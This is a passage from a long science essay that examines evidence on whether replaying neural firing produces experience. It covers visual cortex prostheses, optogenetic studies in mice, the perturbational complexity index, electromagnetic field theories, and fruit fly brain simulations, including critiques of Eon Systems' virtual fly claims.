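People can say what they see, so the most direct evidence about experience comes from electrodes in the visual cortex. *The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex* (Brindley and Lewin, 1968) describes a 52-year-old blind woman who was implanted with an array of radio receivers, with electrodes touching the back of her right hemisphere. The array had 80 electrodes, according to *Current status of artificial vision by electrocortical stimulation*. Current through one electrode usually made her see a tiny spot of white light, called a phosphene, at a fixed place in the left half of her visual field. She could distinguish the spots produced by electrodes 2.4 millimetres apart, and stimulating several electrodes together made her see simple patterns.

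Two of Brindley and Lewin's observations suggest that the rest of her brain was contributing to what she saw. When she moved her eyes voluntarily, the spots moved with them, although the electrodes stayed where they were. Her brain was presumably combining the artificial signal with information about where her eyes were pointing. Also, most spots vanished as soon as the current stopped, but strong stimulation sometimes left spots that lasted up to two minutes.

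Later researchers inserted finer electrodes into the cortex, where they need much less current. *Feasibility of a visual prosthesis for the blind* (Schmidt, Bak and colleagues, 1996) reports that 34 of 38 such electrodes produced phosphenes in a woman who had been blind for 22 years.

Phosphenes do not combine well into a picture when they are used like dots on a screen. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020) stimulated five electrodes at once in one participant, who saw two large spots instead of the five the researchers expected. Stimulating the electrodes one after another, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm, worked better. The researchers could also move a phosphene smoothly between the positions produced by two electrodes by changing how they divided the current. In one blind participant, the spot appeared 13.3 degrees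 to the side with all the current in one electrode, 5.4 degrees with all of it in the other, and 9.8 degrees with equal shares in both.

Lab Manager reports on tests with four sighted people, who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy, and two blind people. One blind participant, with five electrodes, correctly named 14 of 15 patterns drawn from a set of five. The other, with six electrodes, correctly named 37 of 40 patterns drawn from a set of four, and described one as "N as in Nancy".

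The firing that produced these letters can't have been much like the firing a printed letter produces. A printed T excites neurons that prefer vertical or horizontal lines, whereas an electrode excites every neuron near it, regardless of preference. Beauchamp and colleagues suggest that the moving stimulation activated motion-processing circuits, and that these helped produce the perception of a shape. If so, much of the processing took place in neurons that the electrodes didn't stimulate directly.

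These experiments support a modest version of the signal claim, that artificial firing can cause an experience without light entering the eye. They don't test whether the same firing always causes the same experience, because they didn't reproduce the same firing.

### The newest prosthesis trials

In a trial published in 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues implanted 96 electrodes for six months in the visual cortex of a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that 88 of the electrodes produced phosphenes (perceived spots of light) and that she learned to recognise letters such as I, L and O. The electrodes could also record neural activity, so the researchers could compare it with what she saw. On some electrodes, early pulses raised the activity slightly and she saw nothing, while later pulses raised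 it more and she saw a phosphene.

The relation between firing and experience was irregular, although the trial's results look like good evidence that more firing brings experience. In *Raising the stakes for cortical visual prostheses*, a commentary on the trial, Beauchamp, Bosking and colleagues point out that stimulation seemed to reduce the firing of nearby cells in some cases. A line of electrodes didn't always give a line of phosphenes, and some patterns designed to look like letters gave nothing recognisable.

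*The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later participant in the same research programme, a 65-year-old man who had been completely blind for more than three years because of damage to both optic nerves. Two days after surgeons implanted 100 electrodes, while researchers were testing the currents needed for phosphenes, he said that he could see people moving near him. He then correctly described the position of a researcher's arms each time they moved. His sight improved over the following months, even in tests with the implant switched off, and part of the improvement was still there 18 months after surgeons removed the implant. This is one case, and his vision remained very poor. But it complicates this kind of research, because an experience that follows stimulation may result from a change in how the visual system works rather than directly from the electrodes'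 signals.

Surgeons have also implanted a wireless device called the ICVP in a third blind person. According to a Greek news report, Newsbeast's *Εμφύτευμα εγκεφάλου για τεχνητή όραση τοποθετήθηκε σε τρίτο τυφλό ασθενή στις ΗΠΑ*, the device has 544 electrodes on 34 stimulators. Laws (2026) writes in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that the team compares the resulting vision to looking through the holes of a colander. Users can't read or recognise faces with it, but it is meant to help them with tasks that need some visual guidance.

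*Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that monkeys with a 1,024-channel implant could identify directions of motion from sequences of phosphenes with 70 to 80% accuracy. For people, however, *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* concludes that the evidence still mainly supports perceiving simple shapes and letters, and locating objects.

### Memories and visual patterns in mice

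Electrodes excite whatever cells are near them, but optogenetics lets researchers choose cells by their earlier activity, so stimulating them is closer to replaying that activity. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), Liu, Ramirez and colleagues used mice in which active neurons in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, made a light-sensitive channel unless the mice were eating a certain drug. The researchers withdrew the drug, gave the mice electric shocks in one chamber while active neurons were being labelled with the channel, and then restored the drug to stop further labelling. Later, in a different chamber where the mice had not been shocked, the researchers shone blue light on the labelled cells, and the mice froze, as frightened mice do.

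The controls make the result convincing. Light didn't cause freezing in mice that had never received shocks, or in mice whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive channel. Nor did it cause freezing in mice whose cells had been labelled in a harmless chamber and that had received their shocks elsewhere.

The experiment reactivated the cells that had been active before, but not in their original sequence. The light drove all of them together in regular pulses, 20 times a second. This was a poor copy on the pattern reading of "signals", but it was enough to bring back the behaviour. The labelled cells probably started activity elsewhere, and the connections that the mice had formed during the shocks then produced the behaviour.

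Other researchers have used beams of light to stimulate individually selected neurons. In *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained mice to distinguish two orientations of a striped pattern. When they then stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one of the orientations, the mice responded as if they had seen it. Once enough of the chosen neurons fired, activity spread to many others that respond most strongly to the same orientation. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) used a similar task and needed to stimulate only two neurons that were well placed to activate a larger group. The group's firing could trigger the mice's learned response with no pattern on the screen.

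These mouse studies are weaker evidence about experience than the studies on people, because a mouse that freezes or licks a spout hasn't reported an experience. They are better evidence about how stimulation works. Two neurons can't contain a striped pattern, so stimulating them can only start a process that the rest of the cortex completes.

### Why a stimulated brain is not a replayed brain

All of these experiments control a few cells and leave the rest uncontrolled. Michael Beauchamp told Technology Networks (*Blind adults were able to see letters traced on their brain*) that the primary visual cortex alone contains half a billion neurons. Even 544 electrodes would be only one for about every 920,000 of these neurons. The stimulated cells send spikes to their neighbours, which combine them with other signals, fire or stay silent, and affect other cells in turn.

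Unlike a voltage clamp, the electrodes also allow each neuron's other inputs to keep affecting it. Every result so far is therefore compatible with both the view that experience requires neurons to act on one another and the view that firing is enough. The two views differ only about a brain in which the artificial activity replaces the interaction, and no experimenter has produced one.

### Firing without experience

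Dreamless sleep is a better case for distinguishing the two views because neurons in the cortex keep firing, at average rates close to those of waking. However, about once a second, large groups of them fall silent together for a fraction of a second.

Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005), in *Breakdown of Cortical Effective Connectivity During Sleep*, tested how far activity could spread. They excited the cortex with a brief pulse from a magnetic coil held against the scalp and recorded the response with scalp electrodes. When participants were awake, the response spread to other areas, some of them centimetres away, and lasted about 300 milliseconds. In deep sleep, the initial response was larger, but it stayed near the coil and died out quickly.

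Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, turned this difference into a number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They estimate from the scalp recording which patches of cortex respond to the pulse at each moment, and make a table with a row for each patch and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the patch is responding more than chance would explain, and 0 if it isn't. They then use a compression algorithm, like those that shrink computer files, to count how many different patterns the table contains. The index is

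PCI = c · log₂L / (L · H)

where L is the number of entries in the table and c is the number of distinct patterns. H depends on the share of ones, p, by the formula H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A large random table with the same share of ones would have about L · H / log₂L distinct patterns, so the index compares the brain's response with a random one and would be close to 1 if they were equally varied. A response that stays in one place has few patterns and scores low. So does one in which the whole cortex rises and falls together.

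Healthy people scored between 0.44 and 0.67 when awake and between 0.18 and 0.28 in dreamless sleep. Under three anaesthetics, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.31.

The usual threshold, 0.31, comes from *Stratification of Unresponsive Patients by an Independently Validated Index of Brain Complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016). The researchers measured 150 people who could say, at the time or on waking, whether they had been having an experience. The threshold separated experience from its absence without error, but this somewhat overstates its accuracy because the researchers chose it using the same 150 people. They then tested it on 38 patients with brain injuries who showed small but definite signs of consciousness, and 36 of them (95%) scored above it. Of 43 patients who showed no such signs, 9 also scored above it. These nine may have been conscious but unable to show it,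 or the index may have been wrong, and there was no independent way to find out.

A person can be unresponsive and still have experiences, and the index seems to track experience rather than responsiveness. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (2015), Sarasso, Boly and colleagues found low scores in participants given propofol or xenon, who afterwards reported no experiences. Participants given ketamine were equally unresponsive, but their scores were as high as when they were awake, and they later described vivid dreams.

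### What the index measures

Storm, Klink and colleagues (2024), in *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness*, link the index to feedback. Whenever the index falls as people lose consciousness, the waves of activity that normally travel back and forth across the cortex disappear, and they return when the index recovers. Storm and colleagues contrast the index with an older marker, a late brain wave that follows an unexpected sound. That wave is often missing in people who are plainly conscious, perhaps because it depends on attention to the outside world.

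These results count against the idea that any vigorous firing is enough to produce experience. They also fit the view that experience requires neurons to act on one another, since the experimenter disturbs one part of the brain with a pulse and looks for effects in other parts.

But a defender of the signal claim can reply, as with anaesthesia and seizures, that the firing changes along with the interaction. A cortex that keeps falling silent has a different pattern of spikes from a waking one. Only a replay would keep the waking pattern while removing the interaction.

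The index couldn't settle that case either. If the experimenters gave a pulse during the original recording and later replayed everything that followed, the scalp electrodes would pick up much the same varied response. The index would be high, suggesting a conscious brain, although no neuron was affecting any other. If they instead gave a new pulse during the replay, ideal clamps would cancel its effect on the neurons and the index would show no response, suggesting an unconscious brain. Researchers have checked the index only in brains whose neurons could interact, where a varied response and an ability to respond occur together.

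### The brain's electromagnetic field as the signal

Some theories hold that experience depends on the electromagnetic field that the brain's currents produce, rather than on the spikes. This is the clearest version of the claim that the electrical signal matters as a physical event in itself. The neurophysiologist Susan Pockett proposed in 2000 that conscious experiences are identical with certain patterns in the field. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden has argued since 2002 that the field also influences neurons and so helps to control what a person does.

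McFadden's electromagnetic field theory is attractive because it would explain why an experience seems to be a single whole. The information in a brain is spread over billions of separate cells, but the field at any point includes a contribution from all of them.

It is a weaker kind of unity than it sounds. To a good approximation, the fields of different neurons simply add up,

E = E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + …

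and each contribution is the same whether or not the others are there. Nothing in the sum compares or combines them any further until it affects a neuron. The field also has no natural edge at the skull, and the heart produces a much stronger one than the brain. A field theorist therefore has to say which patterns are conscious and why.

There is good evidence that electric fields affect neurons. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous Electric Fields May Guide Neocortical Network Activity*, applied weak fields to slices of ferret cortex that were producing a slow rhythm. Fields as weak as the cortex's own could change the rhythm's timing. Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic Coupling of Cortical Neurons*, found that fields changed the voltage of single neurons in slices of rat cortex by less than half a millivolt. This was enough to influence when the neurons spiked,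 especially if the field changed slowly. Half a millivolt is only about 3% of the rise needed by a neuron that must gain 15 millivolts to fire, so such a field can speed up or delay a spike that is nearly due, but it can't make a resting neuron fire.

In 2019, a group led by Dominique Durand found that a slow wave of activity in a slice of mouse hippocampus could cross a complete cut through the tissue as long as the two pieces were very close together. No synapse spanned the gap, and the researchers attributed the effect to the electric field. This gives a physical reason why cutting brain tissue might differ from cutting it and then moving the pieces apart. Readers of the replay thought experiment may find that distinction hard to defend.

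In these results, the field is another way for neurons to influence one another. That doesn't mean experience is in the field. A functionalist can accept every result and add the field's effects to the rules of her simulation.

### Gold foil and mica

The best-known tests of a field theory are much older. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed that when an animal sees a shape, currents flow through its visual cortex in a corresponding pattern. If he was right, disturbing the currents should disturb what the animal sees.

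In *An Examination of the Electrical Field Theory of Cerebral Integration*, Lashley, Chow and Semmes (1951) tried to disrupt the electric fields in the visual cortex of two monkeys that had learned to distinguish visual patterns. They laid strips of gold foil on one monkey's visual cortex and stuck gold pins into the other's. Gold conducts far better than brain tissue, so it should have short-circuited the voltage differences around it. Both monkeys could still distinguish the patterns.

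Sperry and Miner (1955), in *Pattern Perception Following Insertion of Mica Plates into Visual Cortex*, inserted thin plates of mica, an insulator, into cats' brains to block currents along the cortex. In a companion study, Sperry and his colleagues used metal wires instead. The cats could still distinguish quite similar shapes.

How much these experiments prove depends on the theory. They are strong evidence against Köhler's theory, in which a large, smooth pattern of current guides behaviour. They are weaker evidence against a theory about fine patterns in the field, because a piece of foil or mica distorts the field mainly nearby and leaves most of the cortex as it was. No animal's performance could count against a theory in which the field is conscious but has no effect on behaviour. McFadden's version is easier to test, because a field that controls actions should have measurable effects.

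### What the field theories imply for copies

Even if a computer simulation got every spike right, the computer would not produce the brain's field, because its currents flow through transistors and wires arranged according to the chip's design. Programmers could simulate the field too, but that would only add numbers to memory. A field theory therefore gives no reason to expect the simulation to have the brain's experience, and a field theorist would have no answer to the comparison with a simulated storm.

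If Pockett is right, a device with no neurons and no program could have the experience if it produced the right field. Chip design would also matter, because two computers running the same simulation on different processors would produce different fields, and so might have different experiences or none.

Gidon and colleagues expect a field theorist to say that their participant keeps seeing green during a replay until the surgeon removes her visual cortex, provided that the earlier steps leave the relevant field unchanged, but those steps probably change it. Much of the field that scalp electrodes detect comes from currents at synapses, not from spikes. When the experimenters block the synapses, those currents stop, and the field changes even though every neuron fires on schedule. An active clamp also changes the field, because it injects current at the cell body that would normally enter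 along the dendrites. Only an idle clamp, which injects nothing, leaves the field unchanged. A field theorist therefore has a reason to stop agreeing that she sees green once the synapses are blocked, as many people in Schapiro's poll did, and that reason doesn't depend on cause and effect between neurons.

### Would more electrodes mean less experience?

Gidon and colleagues expect that, if experience requires neurons to affect one another, a visual prosthesis can control only a limited area of cortex before adding electrodes makes the patient's vision worse. There would be no such limit if firing alone were enough.

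They don't say where the limit would be. A simple calculation gives an idea of how it might depend on the theory. Suppose clamps control a randomly chosen fraction f of the neurons in a region. A connection between two neurons still has an effect on firing if the receiving neuron is free, so a fraction 1 − f of the connections still work. But a feedback loop that passes through k neurons works only if all of them are free, and the chance of that is

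(1 − f)ᵏ

When the device controls a tenth of the neurons, 90% of the connections still work, but only 35% of the loops of ten neurons do. When it controls half, fewer than one such loop in a thousand still works. If experience depends on long loops, it should be impaired long before the device controls every neuron.

Present implants are far from this. If each of 544 electrodes could clamp one neuron, f would be about one in a million. When Beauchamp and colleagues stimulated five electrodes, the phosphenes merged into two spots because activity from neighbouring electrodes interacts. This merging is not an early sign of the limit, since the prediction requires that the activity not interact.

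A real test of whether replaying neural activity produces experience would need a device that could excite and silence each neuron in a large area and override the neuron's other inputs. Optogenetics comes closer than electrodes, but nobody can yet do this for an area of human cortex. The device would also have to replay natural activity recorded from the same neurons, and the recording would have to be precise enough for the area to send its usual spikes to the rest of the brain. Otherwise, poor vision would show only that the replay was inaccurate.

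The patient will say that her vision is normal whenever the area's output is normal, so better equipment wouldn't solve the problem with her report. The magnetic pulse doesn't help either, because the clamps stop the controlled area from responding to it, whatever she is experiencing. The experimenters could learn something only if she reported poorer vision while they confirmed that every outgoing spike was correct. That would mean something besides spikes, such as the electric field or a chemical, was carrying information out of the area. This would be an important discovery, but it would show that the replay had left out one of the brain's signals, and would leave open whether a complete replay brings experience.

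## What existing brain simulations store and compute

Programmers can already simulate the entire brain of an insect, although nobody can replay the firing of a whole area of human cortex. Because programmers can inspect every number the simulation uses, they can check what it stores, what it calculates, and how much of its behaviour comes from the animal rather than from the people who wrote the program.

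### A fly's brain as a table of connections

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of a fruit fly's brain based on FlyWire, a connectome, or wiring map, of an adult female. To make a connectome like this, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. According to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), correcting the first version of FlyWire took 33 person-years.

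Shiu and colleagues' model includes 127,400 neurons. For every pair of connected neurons, its files give the number of synapses from one to the other. The connection map doesn't directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, so Shiu and colleagues used another group's predictions of which neurotransmitter each synapse releases. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its synapses were predicted to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise.

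Everything else is the same for every neuron, including the resting voltage, the threshold and the delay before a spike takes effect. Shiu and colleagues took these constants from earlier experiments and models. They chose only one number themselves, the strength per synapse, which they set so that a strong signal from the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make one particular motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

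These files contain no spikes, and until somebody runs the program, the storage claim describes them correctly.

### One step of the calculation

The model is of a type called leaky integrate-and-fire. It describes each neuron by two changing numbers, its voltage v and the input s from its synapses, both in millivolts:

dv/dt = (s − (v − vᵣ)) / T

ds/dt = −s / τ

The resting voltage vᵣ is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When a spike reaches a neuron, the program adds 0.275 to s for each synapse that carries it, or subtracts 0.275 if the sending neuron is inhibitory. The input s then fades, and v drifts back towards vᵣ, which is the "leak". If v reaches −45 millivolts first, the neuron fires.

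Suppose that A and B each have 100 synapses onto C, and that both fire at once. Their spikes take effect 1.8 milliseconds later and raise C's input s from 0 to 2 × 100 × 0.275 = 55. C's voltage therefore starts to rise at 55/20 = 2.75 millivolts per millisecond. If the program moves forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the first step takes v from −52 to −51.725 and s from 55 to 53.9. The next step starts from those values:

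v = −51.725 + 0.1 × (53.9 − 0.275)/20 ≈ −51.457

After a little over 4 milliseconds of such steps, v passes −45 and C fires. If only A fires, s starts at 27.5, v never rises above about −47.7, and C does not fire. The circuit is again an AND gate, but C's behaviour now follows from the synapse counts instead of a rule written for C. If A had 162 or more synapses onto C, A alone could make C fire.

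When a neuron fires, the program records the time, returns v to −52, holds it there for 2.2 milliseconds and passes the spike on. It doesn't calculate the electrical pulse itself. Someone who thinks experience depends on that electrical event would say that this model doesn't even describe it.

The experimenters start each run by making some sensory neurons fire at random moments, at a chosen average rate. These moments differ between runs, so the resulting spikes do too, and Shiu and colleagues used 30 runs for each experiment. The program must compute these spikes, because nobody has recorded every spike in a fly's brain for it to replay. The results also depend on the map. When the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron fired in every run, but when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

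One simulated second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread, so the model runs about 300 times slower than the fly.

### Testing the model on live flies

The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with. A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, so researchers can watch the fly to tell whether MN9 has been active.

Shiu and colleagues manipulated neurons inside the model as well as its inputs, as Kanai and Ma's test requires. They activated the sugar-sensing neurons, silenced each of the 200 most active neurons in turn, and measured how much MN9's firing fell. They also activated each of the 200 alone. By their criteria, 47 neurons could make MN9 fire, and 14 of these were also needed for its normal response to sugar.

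Earlier experiments identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a living fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight activated MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for the response in living flies, and the model identified three of them.

Predictions tested only after the model made them are better evidence, because researchers can't have adjusted the model to fit the results. For example, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to an attraction to mildly salty food, reduced MN9's firing in the model. When the researchers used light to activate these neurons in living flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak sugar solution. The model also predicted that bitter-sensing neurons could completely suppress the response to strong sugar but that Ir94e neurons couldn't, and the flies behaved as predicted.

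Another test shows how running a model can give a different answer from counting direct connections. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly excited the grooming neuron, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three other neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron. This may explain the difference, but nobody has tested it in flies.

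### Where the figure of 95% comes from

Eon Systems, a start-up that later gave this model a virtual body, advertises it as 95% accurate. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote in a post, excerpted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* attributes a much stronger claim to Eon, that an algorithm matches the virtual neurons' firing to that of real neurons with 95% accuracy.

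The 95% accuracy figure can be calculated from Shiu and colleagues' largest experiment, although they don't give it as the model's accuracy. They bred flies in which red light activates a single cell type, and tested ten flies for each of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. They then compared the results with the model's response when they activated the same cells in the model 50 times a second.

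| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 cell types | 1 cell type |
| Model predicted that they would not | 4 cell types | 91 cell types |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 cell types (95%). But most cell types have no effect on the proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have been correct for 92 (87%). The more informative result is that the model correctly predicted an effect for 10 of the 14 cell types that have one. Shiu and colleagues report 91% accuracy across all 164 predictions they could check, or 84% without this experiment.

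That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but it doesn't support the claim Wright reports. Most of these predictions are about whether something happens, such as a movement or a response to a taste, so confirming them doesn't show how closely the simulated spikes match real ones. Shiu and colleagues also say the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

### What the fly model leaves out

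Some of the model's failed predictions show what it is missing. One cell type, Phantom, makes living flies extend the proboscis even though it seems to be inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues suspect that it silences another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because, unlike a living brain, it has no activity for Phantom to suppress until something excites its neurons.

Another cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in living flies, but the model predicted almost no role for it. The researchers suspected that it releases neuropeptides, chemicals that can travel beyond the synapse and change how other cells behave. When they reduced Usnea's supply of an enzyme needed to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model includes neither neuropeptides nor gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells that don't show up in these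 microscope images.

The model's results also depend heavily on the neurotransmitter predictions. About a quarter of the fly's neurons probably use glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit in flies. When Shiu and colleagues assumed that glutamate excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false positive rate in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%.

The model also has no hunger and cannot learn. Its synapses keep the same strengths throughout a run, so nothing that happens to it leaves a memory. These objections concern missing biology, which programmers could add if they knew the details. The objection that the model's behaviour is scripted doesn't apply, because its makers fitted only one number and took everything else from the map or from earlier research.

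### Other animals, and larger simulations

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011, but hasn't yet produced a virtual worm that behaves like a living one. Part of the problem is that the connections alone are a poor guide to how activity spreads, because neurons also signal to one another outside synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings of worms that show this.

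In 2015, the Blue Brain Project, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, published a simulation of a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. It divides each neuron's branches into many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. The researchers filled the volume with copies of about a thousand reconstructed cells. Because they had no connectome of this tissue, they used statistical rules to place synapses where branches came close together. Some of the simulation's activity matched recordings that the team hadn't used to build it, but the circuit isn't a copy of any particular rat's.

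Markram wanted to simulate a human brain next, and the European Union funded the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about 600 million euros. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists protested that its aims were too narrow and its management poor. Under new leadership, the project turned to brain atlases, shared data and new computers, and it never simulated a human brain in such detail. One of its computers, BrainScaleS, gives simulated neurons their own physical circuits, which a functionalist or a supporter of IIT may consider more important than the size of the simulation.

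Other groups have since run larger simulations. In 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2025, American and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex in detail.

| Simulation | Neurons | Model of each neuron | Source of the connections | Time to compute one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
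| Fly brain (2024) | 127,400 | one voltage | connectome | 5 minutes on one processor thread |
| Rat cortex (2015) | about 31,000 | branches and ion channels | statistical rules | more than a second on a supercomputer |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | about 9 million | branches and ion channels | statistical rules | about 32 seconds on Fugaku |
| Human brain (2024) | 86 billion | one voltage | brain scans | one to two minutes on 14,012 graphics processors |

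The largest simulation, by the Fudan group, is the one least closely based on a particular brain. A scanner shows the main bundles of fibres between regions but not which neuron connects to which, so the program has to fill those connections in. The group checked its simulation against changes in blood oxygen, which a scanner measures about once a second. Each point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so many different firing patterns would give the same result. The group also adjusted the model to fit the person's scan, which makes the match between them less surprising.

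The mouse simulation was mainly a test of what the computer could do. It shows that speed is no longer the main obstacle for a brain of that size, because a program that runs 32 times slower than real time is still usable. Researchers still lack the wiring map and the properties of each cell and synapse. A computational functionalist who expects experience in an accurate emulation therefore has no reason to expect a particular person's experience in the Fudan simulation, even though it has enough neurons.

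### A virtual fly in a sandpit

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks through a sandpit, cleans its antennae and then eats slices of banana. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Uploading usually means making an emulation that continues an individual's mind.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful, calling the fly a work in progress that combines parts other researchers had already published. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Shiu also worked on the project. Eon Systems puts its size at about 140,000 neurons, the same as the annotated FlyWire map, but the published model has 127,400.

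The body has 87 joints and comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It moves in a program that simulates forces and contact. Every 15 milliseconds, the two halves of the system exchange information:

- Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. For example, sugar on the legs activates taste neurons, and "virtual dust" activates touch neurons in the antennae.
- The brain model calculates the spikes that follow.
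- The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of them control steering, another controls speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
- The body moves, which changes what the senses detect.

A real fly's brain sends commands to its body through more than 1,000 neurons, and the circuits that receive them control how each leg moves. In the virtual fly, those circuits are replaced by separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, that turn a command such as "faster" into leg movements. The team also chose by hand how strongly each output neuron would affect the body. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

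The objection about scripted or fitted parts therefore applies to the virtual fly, although it didn't apply to the brain model alone. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, published by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a body already trained to walk can make almost any signal look like fly behaviour, even one from random numbers or a model of another animal's brain. Researchers have already connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until it walked realistically.

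The brain model doesn't produce the fly's steps. Carboncopies Foundation calls the movements hard-coded, which isn't quite right if controllers learned them by imitation. Wright reports that Wissner-Gross had written that the video didn't show "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology". This may be literally true, since imitation learning is a different method, but few viewers would have guessed that controllers trained to copy real flies produced the walk.

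The video also shows a fly brain with flickering neurons. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, this activity comes from a second model, which represents the fly's visual system. Eon Systems says the visual activity is currently "decorative", because it has little influence on the fly's behaviour shown next to it.

The brain model still contributes the links from sugar to feeding and from dust to grooming, and Shiu and colleagues had tested both circuits on live flies. Eon Systems could measure the model's contribution to the demonstration by shuffling the connection strengths, as Shiu and colleagues did. If the simulated fly still found the banana and groomed at the right moments, its connectome would hardly matter. Carboncopies Foundation asks for a stricter test, in which researchers compare activity in the model with activity in a living fly.

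Outsiders couldn't easily run such tests at first. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released code for the brain model but not for the new part, its connection to the body. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how one person rebuilt some of the system in about three days from Eon's description.

Eon next aims to simulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. Futurism reports that Wissner-Gross wrote that this is now a question "of scale, not of kind". There are two reasons to doubt this. First, nobody has a connectome of a mouse brain, and Wright notes that a recent project took nine years to map part of a mouse's visual system. Second, Mineault explains that learning shapes much of what a mammal's cortex does, whereas flies' brains are very similar to one another and their wiring largely determines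 what their circuits do. A map that gives only the number of synapses might therefore reveal less about a mouse than about a fly.

### Fly brains that play video games

Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system in *Cell* on 3 September 2026 (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Mineault considers this a potentially major advance because a simulated brain could now control a virtual body through the fly's own motor circuits.

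*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, gives the number of neurons as 166,691. The map is complete in that it contains almost every neuron, but it doesn't contain every connection. Software detected 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal, but human proofreaders could link both the sender and the receiver to known neurons for only 40.1% of them, or about 125 million. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), written for Google, which worked on the map, gives the same figure of 125 million. The software also missed about a fifth of the real connections, and about a fifth of those it reported were mistakes. A model can still work if the errors are spread evenly, since most strong connections consist of many synapses, but a simulation that uses this map does not have the fly's exact wiring.

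Within days, software developers were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes several of these projects. In Alex Wormuth's project, each frame of the shooting game *Doom* stimulates sensory neurons in a simulated fly brain, and the program converts the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons to test whether the simulated fly will learn. In Jessica Paquette's project, a fly brain plays *Super Mario 64*, and Mario jumps around and keeps bumping into walls. A third developer ran all the neurons inside *Minecraft* and used them to move a virtual fly.

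IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, an Italian report on using a map of a fly's brain to run *Doom*, says the developers decided which cells would correspond to which commands. A fly has no neurons for firing a gun, so a person has to decide what the spikes mean in the game, even if the program calculates them afresh, as Shiu and colleagues' model does.

Mineault examined whether the demonstrations form a full loop, in which what the fly senses determines how it moves. He concluded that most of those whose source he could find do not. His clearest example is a video of a fly playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which the player cuts through blocks in time to music. The developer acknowledged that the system was overtrained on one piece of music and couldn't play others. It also made little use of what the fly saw. It therefore had much the same defect as Kanai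 and Ma's trace player, which gave the right outputs for one series of inputs but couldn't adapt to another.

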